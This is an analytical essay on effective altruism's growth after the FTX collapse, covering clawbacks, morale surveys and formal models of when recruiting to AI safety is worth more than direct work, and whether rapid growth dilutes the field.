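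MacAskill shared some of the critics' concerns. He warned against luxury, said that bad nonprofits tend to survive for too long, and noted that funding could fall sharply if FTX crashed. He praised FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, as an example of good public behaviour for being a vegan and driving a Toyota Corolla. The critics had worried about students who pretended to be altruists for a free trip, but Bankman-Fried, a donor who looked frugal, did the movement the most harm.

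### FTX collapses

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned at about the same time. They wrote in their resignation letter, quoted in Fortune (2022), that they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

There seems to be no public total for the money promised but not paid. In June, the fund expected to approve another $25 million soon, and regrantors had spent less than a third of the $100 million or more set aside for them. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had been awarded over $100,000 each, according to an article carried by the American Bankruptcy Institute, and university projects had been awarded over $13 million in total.

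Grantees who had already received their money also risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, the people who wind it up can try to recover payments it made beforehand and use them to repay creditors. A charity can face such a claim, called a clawback, even if it accepted and spent the money in good faith.

The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that it had paid $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. A law firm it hired found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into separate organisations, partly because the crisis had shown the disadvantages of having so many within one legal structure.

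The people winding up FTX had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX examiner report*, a summary of a court-ordered review. They had a list of more than 1,200 donations and pursued the largest first, but also sent demands to some people with grants below $50,000. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for most new claims passed in November 2024. Many grantees had therefore been unsure for two years whether they would have to repay money they had already spent.

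### Who filled the gap?

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the obvious replacement, first paused most new longtermist funding. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it promised to honour existing commitments and consider urgent requests. The pause ended in January 2023. It also invited applications from grantees who had lost promised money or who wanted to set aside what they had received to return to FTX's creditors.

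Open Philanthropy's public replacement grants include a total of $753,162 to individuals who had planned a career change with Future Fund money. That was less than 1% of what the Future Fund had awarded by June. Through the same call for applications, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for research on how neural networks generalise. A small group called Nonlinear offered emergency funding within days of the collapse.

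Giving did not collapse across all of the movement's causes. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* reports that its annual giving nearly doubled in two years to over $750 million. This happened even though its assets had fallen by about half, according to a Longterm Wiki summary of the report. With a long record and diversified programmes, Open Philanthropy could keep giving through that loss, whereas the Future Fund had one source of money and had existed for less than nine months.

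### Morale and reputation

Members' average satisfaction with the movement fell slightly, from 7.26 out of 10 in 2020 to 6.95 among people who answered *EA Survey 2022* after FTX collapsed. In Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, from December 2022, around half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's leaders, norms and central organisations.

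Morale was lower still a year later. *Updates on community health survey results* describes a survey of 398 people, most of whom answered in December 2023. Their average satisfaction was 6.77, and 39% said they had become less engaged over the past year, while 29% had become more engaged. Almost a third had stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted its ideas. Among those who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% called FTX a very important reason, and 22% said the same about how the movement chose its priorities.

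These numbers are probably too favourable, because people who left in disgust were unlikely to answer. In the Netherlands, the number of people who finished an introductory course at a university group fell 27%, from 291 in 2022 to 212 in 2023, according to a discussion summarised on Longterm Wiki. But organisers also noticed students moving from general effective altruism to AI safety groups, so some of the missing students may have joined those instead.

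West (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, concluded from several surveys that public attitudes toward effective altruism had changed little overall. Most people had never heard of effective altruism, and many who had did not know about FTX. Attitudes seemed worse among people who knew about the collapse. Their opinions matter more than the national average for a movement that recruits at universities and needs the trust of journalists and officials.

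### Growth resumes

Engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes declined moderately in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the Centre made growth an explicit goal again and aimed for 7.5–10%. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported growth of 20–25% at every level of involvement, from casual readers to people in high-impact jobs.

| People taking part | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
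|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global, the main conferences | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| EAGx, regional conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
| EA Summits, smaller introductory events | 409 | 1,095 | +168% |
| Online events | 1,230 | 2,630 | +114% |
| Graduates of online courses | 561 | 769 | +37% |
| Highly engaged members of groups in two support programmes | about 236 | about 359 | +52% |
| People who logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |

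(The percentages come from the counts. The Centre's own figure for EAGx is 20%.)

Giving What We Can (GWWC) grew throughout the crisis. It had about 7,000 members in spring 2022 and reached 10,000 people with a 10% pledge in 2025, when 1,080 joined. *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026) aims for about 1,500 new pledges in 2026, and eventually a million people who give $3 billion a year. However, the organisation can see the giving of only about 30% of its pledgers, and it has weak evidence that many of the others are not keeping their promise.

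The Centre for Effective Altruism's strategy, which it calls "sustainable momentum", is to recruit people, improve the movement's reputation and find more sources of funding. *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that the Centre's staff grew from 42 to 66 in 2025, while spending rose by only 0.4% like for like. The Centre set a growth target of 10–15% for 2026, higher than its 2025 target but below its actual growth that year, so that staff could prepare for faster growth from 2027. It also promised not to lower admission standards, overload mentors or simplify its ideas just to reach a target.

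The Centre's promise about its ideas is close to the fidelity argument, but the Centre no longer tries to avoid wide publicity. It has redesigned its website, published short profiles of members and looked for people to speak publicly for the movement. FTX had shown the limits of controlling the message. Bankman-Fried had heard about earning to give from MacAskill in person, as the fidelity argument recommends, and he was dishonest even though he understood the idea well.

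### A comparison with farmed animals

Farmed-animal advocacy also grew with one dominant funder. Open Philanthropy began making farm animal welfare grants in 2016, when the movement had few large donors, and became the largest. Much of the money supported campaigns to persuade companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A funder can check fairly soon whether a company has made that promise, and later whether it has kept it. The Future Fund had no comparable test for most longtermist projects, and would have had too little time to apply one.

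The Future Fund did not include animals in its published list of areas, so farmed-animal groups had less to lose when the fund failed. Smaller donors have recently added to the money available. The Animal Welfare Fund, which pools donations, raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre credits the fund's full-time head and active search for projects. The fund's 2025 total shows that a movement with a dominant funder can still attract other donors, though one good year is not enough to show that slow growth under a patient funder works better.

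### Growth policy or outside events?

Effective altruists recruited the donors, but the donors' wealth depended on markets. MacAskill gave a talk on earning to give at MIT in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student there, and can take some credit for Bankman-Fried's interest in giving. The $16.5 billion came from a crypto boom and, as it turned out, from a business that was defrauding its customers. Moskovitz's wealth roughly tripled between 2015 and 2021, mainly because Facebook's share price rose and his second company, Asana, went public.

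The flattening of public interest after 2017 is harder to explain. Todd attributed the slower growth in media reach to the decision to focus on existing members. Yet *Why hasn't effective altruism grown since 2015?* describes the flat trend as surprising, because several organisations were still being paid to expand the movement. Another possible explanation is that the novelty wore off. Nobody ran outreach in some cities and withheld it in others, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

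Fraud caused FTX's collapse, and falling technology shares would have tightened budgets in 2022 even without it. The Future Fund approved grants quickly and encouraged people to change careers, which increased the number of people the collapse hurt. Those people had little protection when the funding stopped. Slower grantmaking would have exposed fewer of them and left more money in FTX for creditors, but it would also have paid for less of the research that grantees completed.

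Some of the recovery in 2025 clearly came from deliberate decisions by EA organizations. The Centre ran nine EA Summits instead of three, and total attendance nearly tripled, though the average per event fell from about 136 people to 122. It also moved a conference to New York and sent more emails to possible attendees. At Giving What We Can, conference booths and partnerships brought in about 30% of new pledges. But the Centre does not claim credit for the movement's more stable reputation, which may have more to do with the passage of time.

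The new strategy probably contributed less to the growth in the number of people in high-impact jobs. Among people who had used the Centre's programmes in the previous three years, that number rose from about 2,250 to 2,700 in 2025, and the Centre thinks it grew about as fast in 2024. Most of these people had first taken part before the strategy began, many of them while attendance was falling. More likely, the number grew because employers had more jobs to offer, especially in AI safety, where funding was rising quickly.

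## When is recruiting worth more than doing the work?

The Centre for Effective Altruism turned away from mass publicity and later made growth a goal again. Both times it had to judge whether people would do more good by working on a problem or by persuading others to work on it. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives the simplest argument for recruiting. Suppose a researcher can spend a few weeks either on direct work or on persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for a whole career. If the friend agrees, and would otherwise have done something unimportant, the researcher has almost doubled their own lifetime impact.

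The argument for recruiting cannot hold for everyone, because a movement whose members only recruited would never get any work done. It also depends on how many friends say no. Owen Cotton-Barratt, and later Nuño Sempere and Phil Trammell, built models of when a movement should favour recruiting. Neither model has a fixed deadline, though many people in AI safety believe they face one.

### Awareness and inclination

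*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) describes each person by their awareness, which is how much they know about the movement, and their inclination, which is how favourably they see it or would see it if they knew more. People who are high on both make up the movement, and people who know it well and dislike it are its opponents. As word spreads, awareness rises and inclination may shift a little in either direction. Supporters tend to make other people more favourable, and opponents tend to make them less so.

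Cotton-Barratt expects a movement to end up in one of four states:

- Saturation, where the movement has enough people to do all the useful work and needs no more. Raising money for one specific project is an example.
- Collapse, where people turn against the movement, or its supporters lose interest and nobody replaces them. His example is Marxism.
- Controversy, where almost everyone knows about the movement and some take part, but many do not support it, as with abortion.
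- Acceptance, where support becomes normal, as it did for taking lead out of consumer products.

He also distinguishes publicity from advocacy. Publicity makes many people aware of the movement, for example through a stunt that newspapers report widely. Advocacy reaches fewer people but leaves them with a more favorable view of the movement, for example through a persuasive opinion piece. If a movement is heading for saturation or acceptance, its final size is more or less fixed, so outreach only changes how soon it gets there, and publicity is usually faster. In a controversy, the final size depends on what people come to think of the movement, so advocacy is usually better.

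Cotton-Barratt thought effective altruism could hardly run out of useful things to do, which rules out saturation. He thought controversy was the most likely outcome, and expected much the same for the causes linked to it.

### What one recruit is worth

His first worked example has a fixed final size. A movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. An outreach project brings in 10 extra people, so the movement is now where it would have been tomorrow. If all later growth also happens a day sooner, the gain is:

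extra work = (final size − current size) × time gained

In effect, the movement gives up one day at its present size and gets one more day at its full size. The net gain is 100,000 − 10,000 = 90,000 person-days, or about 250 years of one person's work. Each of the 10 recruits adds about 25 years, mostly through the work of later members, who all join slightly sooner.

The result depends heavily on the movement's final size. A recruit adds less than 3 years if the movement will stop at 20,000 people, but about 2,700 years if it will reach 10 million. The result also depends on current growth. In a movement that already gains 100 people a day, 10 recruits put it only a tenth of a day ahead, so each adds 2.5 years instead of 25. On this model, recruiting is most valuable in a movement that is small, grows slowly and will one day be huge, although slow growth is also a reason to doubt that it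 will ever be huge.

The formula also assumes that outreach speeds up every stage of growth. Somebody who persuades 10 near-members to fill in a form gains 10 names but doesn't add to the people who are about to become near-members. Cotton-Barratt would discount that kind of recruiting by up to a factor of ten. He adds that a recruit matters much less if growth comes mainly from outside causes, such as a new technology or a political event. This applies to AI safety, where chatbots and accidents have probably drawn in many researchers without any recruiting.

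For effective altruism itself, he estimated that recruiting a new member was worth about $300,000 of direct work, and that noticeably improving one knowledgeable person's opinion of the movement was worth about $150,000. He wrote that these numbers were basically guesses. He assumed that the movement had about 3,000 members, was growing by 10 a day and would eventually have a budget averaging $10 billion a year across his scenarios. At that growth rate, it would have had about 25,000 members by 2021, when Todd counted 7,400 active ones. The two men may have counted different people, but the gap suggests that $300,000 was too high.

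### When a stunt costs more than it gains

In the second example, the same movement of 10,000 is on course to reach a million members. A provocative act would bring in 300 people, a month's growth, but permanently put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. That would mean losing about 10,000 of the eventual million members. The act can seem worthwhile if the loss is measured against current membership, since 1% of 10,000 is only 100 people.

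The long run looks different. Moving growth forward by 30 days gains 990,000 × 30 person-days, or about 81,000 years of work. Once the movement has levelled off, it is 10,000 people smaller than it would have been, so it loses 10,000 years of work every year. After twenty years at that level, the loss is 200,000 years, almost two and a half times the gain.

The 1% is an assumption, and at 0.4% the gain and the loss would roughly balance over the same period. They would also balance if the movement lasted only eight years after levelling off. The stunt is therefore a mistake only if the movement is planning for the long term. A movement that expected to finish its work long before those eight years were up would have reason to care mainly about the first comparison, 300 people gained against 100 lost.

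Small changes in opinion can matter this much because activists come from the extreme end of the population. Cotton-Barratt imagines a billion people whose inclination to join a movement follows a bell curve. If only those at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average join, the movement has 72,000 members. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds 35,000 more, an increase of almost half. A real population may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, so the exact figures mean little. But a movement that draws on one person in ten thousand should probably worry about how it looks to people who are almost inclined enough to join.

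Direct work is also advocacy, since it shows that a cause's members are serious and that people can work on the problem. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought that work on existential risk attracted little attention partly because so little of it was credible. He suggested that researchers in the field could recruit best by doing research that clearly helped, even if other research would have helped more in the short term. This argument for direct work is weaker now that the leading machine-learning conferences accept hundreds of AI safety papers a year.

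### The cost of coordination

In a November 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he had left out the important point that doubling a movement's size may produce much less than double the value. Members of a larger movement spend more of their time keeping one another informed and avoiding clashes, and the most useful tasks get done first.

Diminishing returns can greatly reduce the gain from recruiting in the first example. Suppose a movement with ten times as many people gets only about three times as much done, as happens if output rises with the square root of size. Reaching full size a day sooner then gains about 22,000 person-days at today's productivity instead of 90,000, and each recruit adds 6 years instead of 25.

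People also differ in how much they can contribute to a given problem. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the ideal community might include as many as possible of the people who are very well placed to help, and few others who could get in their way. For some problems, this community could be quite small. He thought he had missed this point in 2015 because his main example was global poverty, where even a very large movement benefits from more supporters. Donors to a malaria charity, for example, don't need to coordinate with each other.

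### A model of labour and money

*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) treats a movement as a stock of labour and a stock of capital. The movement can put people and money into direct work or recruiting, and can leave money invested for later. In one version, members can also earn to give, and the movement can hire outsiders. The model finds the plan that does the most good over all future time.

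| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Yearly return on invested money |
| δ | Yearly discount on the future: any preference for earlier benefits, plus the yearly risk of expropriation, of members' values drifting, or of existential catastrophe |
| γ | Yearly growth in what one worker can produce |
| η | How fast extra work loses value. At 0 it never does; at 1, doubling the work done halves the value of the next unit |
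| d | Share of members who leave or die each year |

The main results apply to a "patient" movement, one for which

δ < r − γη

The right-hand side is the reward for waiting. Invested money grows at r, but as workers' productivity grows at γ, more good gets done and each further unit of it matters less, which reduces the reward by γη. If investments return 6% a year, productivity grows by 2% and η is 1, the reward is 4% a year. A movement that discounts the future by less than 4% a year should be willing to wait.

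Many people in AI safety would fail this test. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, and that safety work will be useless afterwards, faces a risk of about 7% a year that money they save will come too late to help.

The number of members in a patient movement approaches a constant if, as Sempere and Trammell assume, recruiting eventually gets much harder and extra money cannot make up for this. Suppose a movement loses 10% of its members a year and can never recruit more than 1,000 a year, however much it spends. If it keeps recruiting 1,000 a year, it will settle at 10,000 members, because at that size it loses as many as it gains. Sempere pointed out that the result depends on this assumption. If quadrupling both the budget and the number of recruiters always quadrupled the number of recruits, a rich enough movement could keep growing.

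Money keeps accumulating while membership levels off. Spending on recruitment and spending on direct work then both grow exponentially, almost always at different rates, so one eventually takes nearly the whole budget. It is the one where money can best substitute for scarce people. If that is recruitment, the movement reaches what Sempere and Trammell call a "Ponzi-esque" state, with nearly all spending on recruitment. Members still divide their time between recruiting and direct work in steady proportions, so direct work continues.

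"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If the two budgets start out equal and grow at 6% and 4% a year, the faster-growing one makes up 87% of the total after a century and 98% after two. The result is therefore a poor guide to a grantmaker's next budget, although Trammell thought it wasn't crazy to believe that the long-run pattern had already begun.

### Objections to the model

Charles He, commenting on the post by Sempere and Trammell, objected that much of the result comes from assuming that labour depreciates and that only active recruitment replaces it. Many effective altruists joined because of something they read online or work they admired, and movements can grow geometrically for a time without paying recruiters. He also doubted that a long-run equilibrium could describe a movement about twelve years old. In his view, effective altruism had more money than people in 2021 because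 share and crypto prices had risen, and the model could make another explanation seem better supported than it was.

Sempere replied that data on people leaving the movement support the assumption, and that earning to give still did worse in the long run in versions of the model where labour also reproduced itself. His reply supports the conclusion about earning to give, but doesn't settle how large a movement can grow. The extra money in 2021 was mostly FTX's, which fits Charles He's explanation.

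Michael Dickens argued that money depreciates too, because donors lose interest and charities that hold money can change their aims. Trammell agreed and said this would lower r, making a movement more likely to count as impatient. FTX's collapse a year later was a much faster depreciation than either had discussed.

Sempere and Trammell acknowledge several limits of their model. They treat all members as alike, so the conclusion that a rich movement should phase out earning to give may not apply to someone exceptionally good at making money. They leave out research that would make later work or recruitment more efficient. The movement in their model also can't reduce δ by preventing a catastrophe, which is what AI safety researchers are trying to do. The model is therefore hard to apply to AI safety, because it leaves out the most important benefit of spending early.

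### How a deadline changes the answer

A much simpler rule shows what a deadline does. Suppose T years remain in which work on a problem is still useful. Somebody can spend the next year on direct work, which yields one year of work. Or they can spend it recruiting n people who would not otherwise have joined. The recruits train for s years and then work until the deadline, for T − 1 − s years each. If everyone is equally productive, recruiting is better only when

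n(T − 1 − s) > 1

If a recruiter brings in one person every two years (n = 0.5) and training takes two years, T must be more than 5. The table shows how many people a recruiter must bring in during the year to break even.

| Years left (T) | Six months' training | Two years' training | Five years' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | impossible | impossible |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.50 | impossible |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
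| 25 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Outreach takes time to reach its full effect, so short timelines make it worth much less. A recruiter who persuades one person in two decades roughly breaks even if there are 25 years left, but with two years left, even a brilliant recruiter achieves nothing if training takes more than a year. Leong (2022) made this point to other organisers in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*

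Training times vary a lot. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, was given a book about superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015 and began safety research in 2022. But in the discussion of Bergal's post, one participant said they had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Fast cases are easier to notice, so the average is probably longer than that.

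The value of n is even less certain. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot Impact's courses now have full-time AI safety jobs. If the courses raised each person's chance of such a career by 10 percentage points, BlueDot has produced the equivalent of about 100 careers. Its team had seven people and started in 2021, so this took at most about 35 years of staff time, and n is about 3. But the 10 points are a guess. If the true effect were 1 point, n would be 0.3, and with two years of training, recruiting would be worth more than doing the work only if more than six years remained.

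There must also be jobs for the recruits. Research fellowships expect to produce about five fellows for every new job. If only one recruit in five finds work, n falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and T must be more than 13 years instead of 5. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, even though they reject most applicants. This suggests more applicants would not lead to more researchers.

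The rule treats a recruiter's time as no more valuable than a recruit's. If a senior researcher does as much in a year as three beginners, the right-hand side becomes 3. With n at 0.5 and two years' training, T must then be more than 9. But the same researcher might also recruit better people than anyone else could, which would strengthen the case for recruiting.

### How long is left?

People in the field disagree about T by decades. One commenter on Bergal's post expected AI to outperform the best human experts in 2028, and thought that perhaps half of the people who started in the coming year would never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter would already have begun to cut back on early-stage recruiting. With about two years left, the table supports cutting back, except on recruits who need only months of training.

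T may differ from the date when transformative AI arrives, though. For a researcher, it may be the date when AI can do their job, while an official who negotiates rules for AI could stay useful for longer. Another participant replied that most of the good that people in AI safety do comes from helping others understand the situation, and very little from research. The commenter agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communications.

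Uncertainty about T favours recruiting. Suppose T is equally likely to be 3 or 15 years, n is 0.5, and training takes two years. In the short case, the recruits finish training just as time runs out, so the year spent recruiting achieves nothing. In the long case, they contribute six years of work. Recruiting therefore adds three years of work on average, compared with one from doing the work directly. A year of work might do more good in the short case because the world would be less prepared, but it would have to do more than five times as much good as in the long case for direct work to come out ahead.

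There is a similar disagreement about how fast to spend money. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, concluded that AI safety funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, they were spending at most 3%. In the model behind *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate stayed at or below 5% even if AI came soon. Its author did not trust the model either, but the different results show how much the best rate depends on assumptions other than when AI arrives.

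Neither rate determines how much should go to recruitment. *Patient vs urgent longtermism* points out that much of what donors call spending is investment, because it funds training, research or community-building in the hope of having more resources later. A donor who expects AI within three years should therefore spend quickly, but be wary of funding things that take five years to produce results.

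### Who should switch?

A field needs both recruiting and direct work, so most people should do whichever they are better at. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the relative value of recruiting matters mainly for people who are about equally good at both. Bergal believes many of these people are now doing the less valuable one. She thinks many of the latest hires at research and policy organisations such as Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could help start a field-building organisation, and would achieve more by doing so.

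Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that her team was funding, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named an effective altruism conference. She warns that the sample came partly from field-building organisations, and that a survey by a funder may have reminded people of what it funds. People who tried a programme and left the field were also unlikely to take part. The survey makes it plausible that recruiting works, but it cannot give a value for n or show that a typical METR researcher would be good at it.

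Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that researchers who could start such an organisation should strongly consider it, but did not know how many could. He described Redwood and MATS as two approaches to getting more safety research done, and found it very unclear which had achieved more. His view carries some weight because he chose Redwood's approach, whereas Bergal funds field-building and 80,000 Hours, which also strongly recommends it, is a field-building organisation.

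### Grow fast or stay small?

One anonymous interviewee told 80,000 Hours that every philanthropist should know about effective altruism and that a few thousand people could never achieve its goals. This is hard to dispute for a movement of donors, because someone with an ordinary job can give 10% of their income without needing a supervisor, and another million such donors would save many lives. Fast growth also helps if members recruit others, because people who join earlier can start recruiting earlier, so later recruits join sooner too. A movement that neglects younger people may disappear when its founders retire.

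*A Brief Argument for Rapid Movement Growth* adds a thought experiment. Imagine that effective altruism had sought mass appeal from the start and was now a hundred times larger, but 99% of its members misunderstood at least one of its core ideas. The 1% who understood them all would be as numerous as the whole movement is today. Leaders would try to teach the other 99%, and nobody would propose expelling them. The paper therefore questions why anyone should object to letting such people join.

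The comparison leaves out how hard it is to expel people. A movement that rejects a growth plan today can adopt it next year, but one that has grown can't easily shrink again, which is a reason to be careful. One commenter also doubted that the 1% would be as effective if they had trouble finding and trusting one another in the crowd.

Another anonymous interviewee wanted a narrow movement, partly because large ones are hard to manage and partly because effective altruists were still working out what effective altruism was. The interviewee suggested aiming for people in the top 10% for altruism and the top 1% for performance in their field. If the two traits are unrelated, one person in a thousand qualifies, so a country with 50 million adults has 50,000 of them, several times the number of active members Todd counted worldwide. A selective movement could therefore still grow a great deal,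 as long as it could find these people and give them something to do.

Cotton-Barratt thought that a small group of strong supporters with no opponents might also change policy more easily than a larger group with vocal opponents. AI safety has mostly worked this way, through experts in government and think tanks. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in Transformer, describes how some campaigners have recently turned to protests and hunger strikes to reach a wider public. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, also in Transformer, suggests that a violent attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. If the public will be alarmed anyway, staying small doesn't prevent hostility, and it leaves others to decide what the alarmed people do.

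Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different kinds of work. Those who want fast growth tend to think of donors and voters, whose contributions add up. Those who want a small community tend to think of research or private advice to officials, where a few people may do most of the good and each newcomer takes up somebody's time. The two sides also disagree about whether mistakes last. A movement loses little by growing clumsily if bad first impressions fade within a year, but Cotton-Barratt's second example applies if they reduce the number of people who will ever join.

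They also disagree about time, though short timelines do not support only one side. One interviewee argued that a movement with little time left should not try to become a mass movement, because its leaders could not do everything at once. The interviewee added that public outreach would be rather deceptive if it hid that most leaders expected the world to change completely within ten years. But protesters and voters need almost no training, so s is close to zero for them. A short deadline is a good reason to stop recruiting students who need five years to become researchers, but a much weaker reason to stop asking people to write to their representatives.

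## Does rapid recruitment dilute a field?

People who want a small, selective community often fear that fast growth will dilute it. Dilution can refer to at least four different problems, and a field could have one without the others.

| Claim | How it would happen | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill falls | Recruits have less experience, or the field accepts weaker applicants to fill its places | Later groups of recruits do worse on the same test, or reviewers who don't know a paper's date rate recent ones lower |
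| Shared knowledge thins | Newcomers learn mostly from other newcomers, so fewer people know about earlier results and mistakes | Researchers repeat old work, or use one term for different things, more often than they used to |
| Goals shift | Newcomers bring the interests they already had, then hire and review others | Topics move towards what recruits did before they joined, with no new reason to prefer those topics |
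| Old work gets a new label | Researchers describe what they already do in the words funders want | The same people's methods stay the same when money arrives, but their titles and grant applications change |

All four claims are about change, but most critics of AI safety research describe its present state. Low standards today are evidence of dilution only if standards used to be higher.

### How many newcomers can a field teach?

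Suppose a field begins the year with N members, grows by a fraction g and loses a fraction a of its original members. Recruits have to cover the growth and replace the leavers, so by the end of the year (g + a)N of the (1 + g)N members are new. The share who joined within the year is

(g + a) / (1 + g)

Only (1 − a)N experienced members remain to teach the newcomers. The table assumes that 5% leave each year. Growth rates of 17% and 40% are the ends of the plausible range for AI safety between 2022 and 2025. The last column assumes that the field has grown at the same rate for at least two years.

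| Yearly growth | Share who joined within the year | Newcomers per experienced member | People with under two years' experience per person with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 17% | 19% | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 25% | 24% | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 40% | 32% | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 53% | 1.1 | 3.4 |

At 25% annual growth, three experienced people share the teaching of one newcomer. If a field doubled in a year, every experienced member would need to teach at least one, including those who are bad at teaching or too busy.

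If a quarter of experienced members can each mentor two people, the field has one mentoring place for every two experienced members. If each newcomer needs one year of supervision, the field can grow by about 42% a year before the places run out. If newcomers need two years, and can't mentor anyone until then, the limit drops to about 16%. Doubling the number of mentors would raise that limit to 34%, while halving the training time would raise it to 42%.

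These limits are too strict for some kinds of work, because recruits with long experience elsewhere need less supervision. But averages across a field don't show how many of the staff at a single organisation are new. After BlueDot Impact's rapid hiring in 2026, at least 14 of its 20 staff were new.

### Does average skill fall?

Inexperience alone lowers a field's average output per person. If a newcomer gets half as much done as an experienced member, the average is 12% below the experienced level in a field that grows 25% a year, and 26% below it in one that doubles every year. The average stays the same while growth is steady, drops when growth speeds up, and recovers when growth slows and the recruits have learned the work. It would fall permanently only if newcomers were less able as well as less experienced.

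Total output can rise while average output per person falls. On the same assumptions, a field of experienced people that doubles in size gets 48% more done in the year. If each newcomer takes up a fifth of an experienced person's year, the gain shrinks to about 28%. If each takes up nearly half of an experienced person's year, there is no gain until the recruits improve.

Average output is also a poor measure of a field when a few people do most of the valuable work. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, five produce 20 units of valuable work each and the rest produce one. Another 100 then join, of whom two produce 20 units each and the other 98 produce half a unit. Average output falls by 27%, from 1.95 units to 1.42, but the field now has seven outstanding researchers instead of five. It is better off unless the newcomers take up too much of the best researchers' time, or produce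 so much weak work that the good work becomes hard to find.

There is little direct evidence about the ability of people working in AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the field largely lacks independent verification, meaning checks by people who did not do the original research. Its evidence so far is a pilot study in which one person assessed ten papers, with no older papers for comparison. A larger study is under way.

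Critics have looked most closely at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, reports that 36% have appeared only as preprints and that 137 have code repositories it classes as stale. But much good machine-learning research circulates as preprints, and a finished benchmark may need no updates. The number of new benchmarks rose by 307% in 2023, fell by 18% in 2024 and fell more steeply in 2025. The surge in new benchmarks therefore seems to have ended while the number of safety papers was still growing.

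Average experience in AI safety has probably fallen since the decade of slow growth before 2020, but nobody has shown that average ability has fallen too. Selective fellowships still reject more than nine applicants in ten, which does not suggest they have run short of able people.

### Does shared knowledge thin?

Researchers who don't know a neighbouring field's old mistakes can easily repeat them. R-Judge, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether a model can tell which records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Its main measure, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, point out that a program could therefore do well by answering "unsafe" every time. Because 52.7% of R-Judge's records are unsafe, this program would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested. Machine-learning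 researchers had described this weakness of F1 ten years before R-Judge.

If people in a field share a lot of knowledge, they should also mean roughly the same thing by its main terms. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) sorted 39 safety benchmarks into seven concepts, such as bias, and ran 53 models on them. Benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. A claim that one model is safer than another may therefore mostly reflect which test its developer chose. However, the researchers sorted the benchmarks themselves, and they note that a broad concept can have several valid meanings. They also did not test whether agreement has declined as the field has grown.

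In large sciences the problem seems to be the reverse, with too many people relying on the same few papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects, from 1960 to 2014. They proposed two ways that publishing many papers quickly could hold back new ideas. First, readers with too much to read fall back on famous papers and judge new work by its relation to them. Second, new ideas get in each other's way, like grains of sand falling on a pile. When the grains fall slowly, one can start an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far.

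The table gives their estimates for fields of different sizes. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Papers published in the field that year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the 50 most-cited papers' ranking to the next year's (1 = identical) | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
| New papers that are more disruptive than not | 49% | 27% | 13% |
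| New papers among the most disruptive 5% of all papers | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Typical time for a successful paper to join the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | – | under 1 year |

The last row is a bad sign because it means that in the largest fields a paper becomes famous almost at once or not at all. Ideas no longer spread gradually from one reader to the next. In electrical and electronic engineering, the less-cited half of papers received 43.7% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, but only slightly over 20% when it published 100,000.

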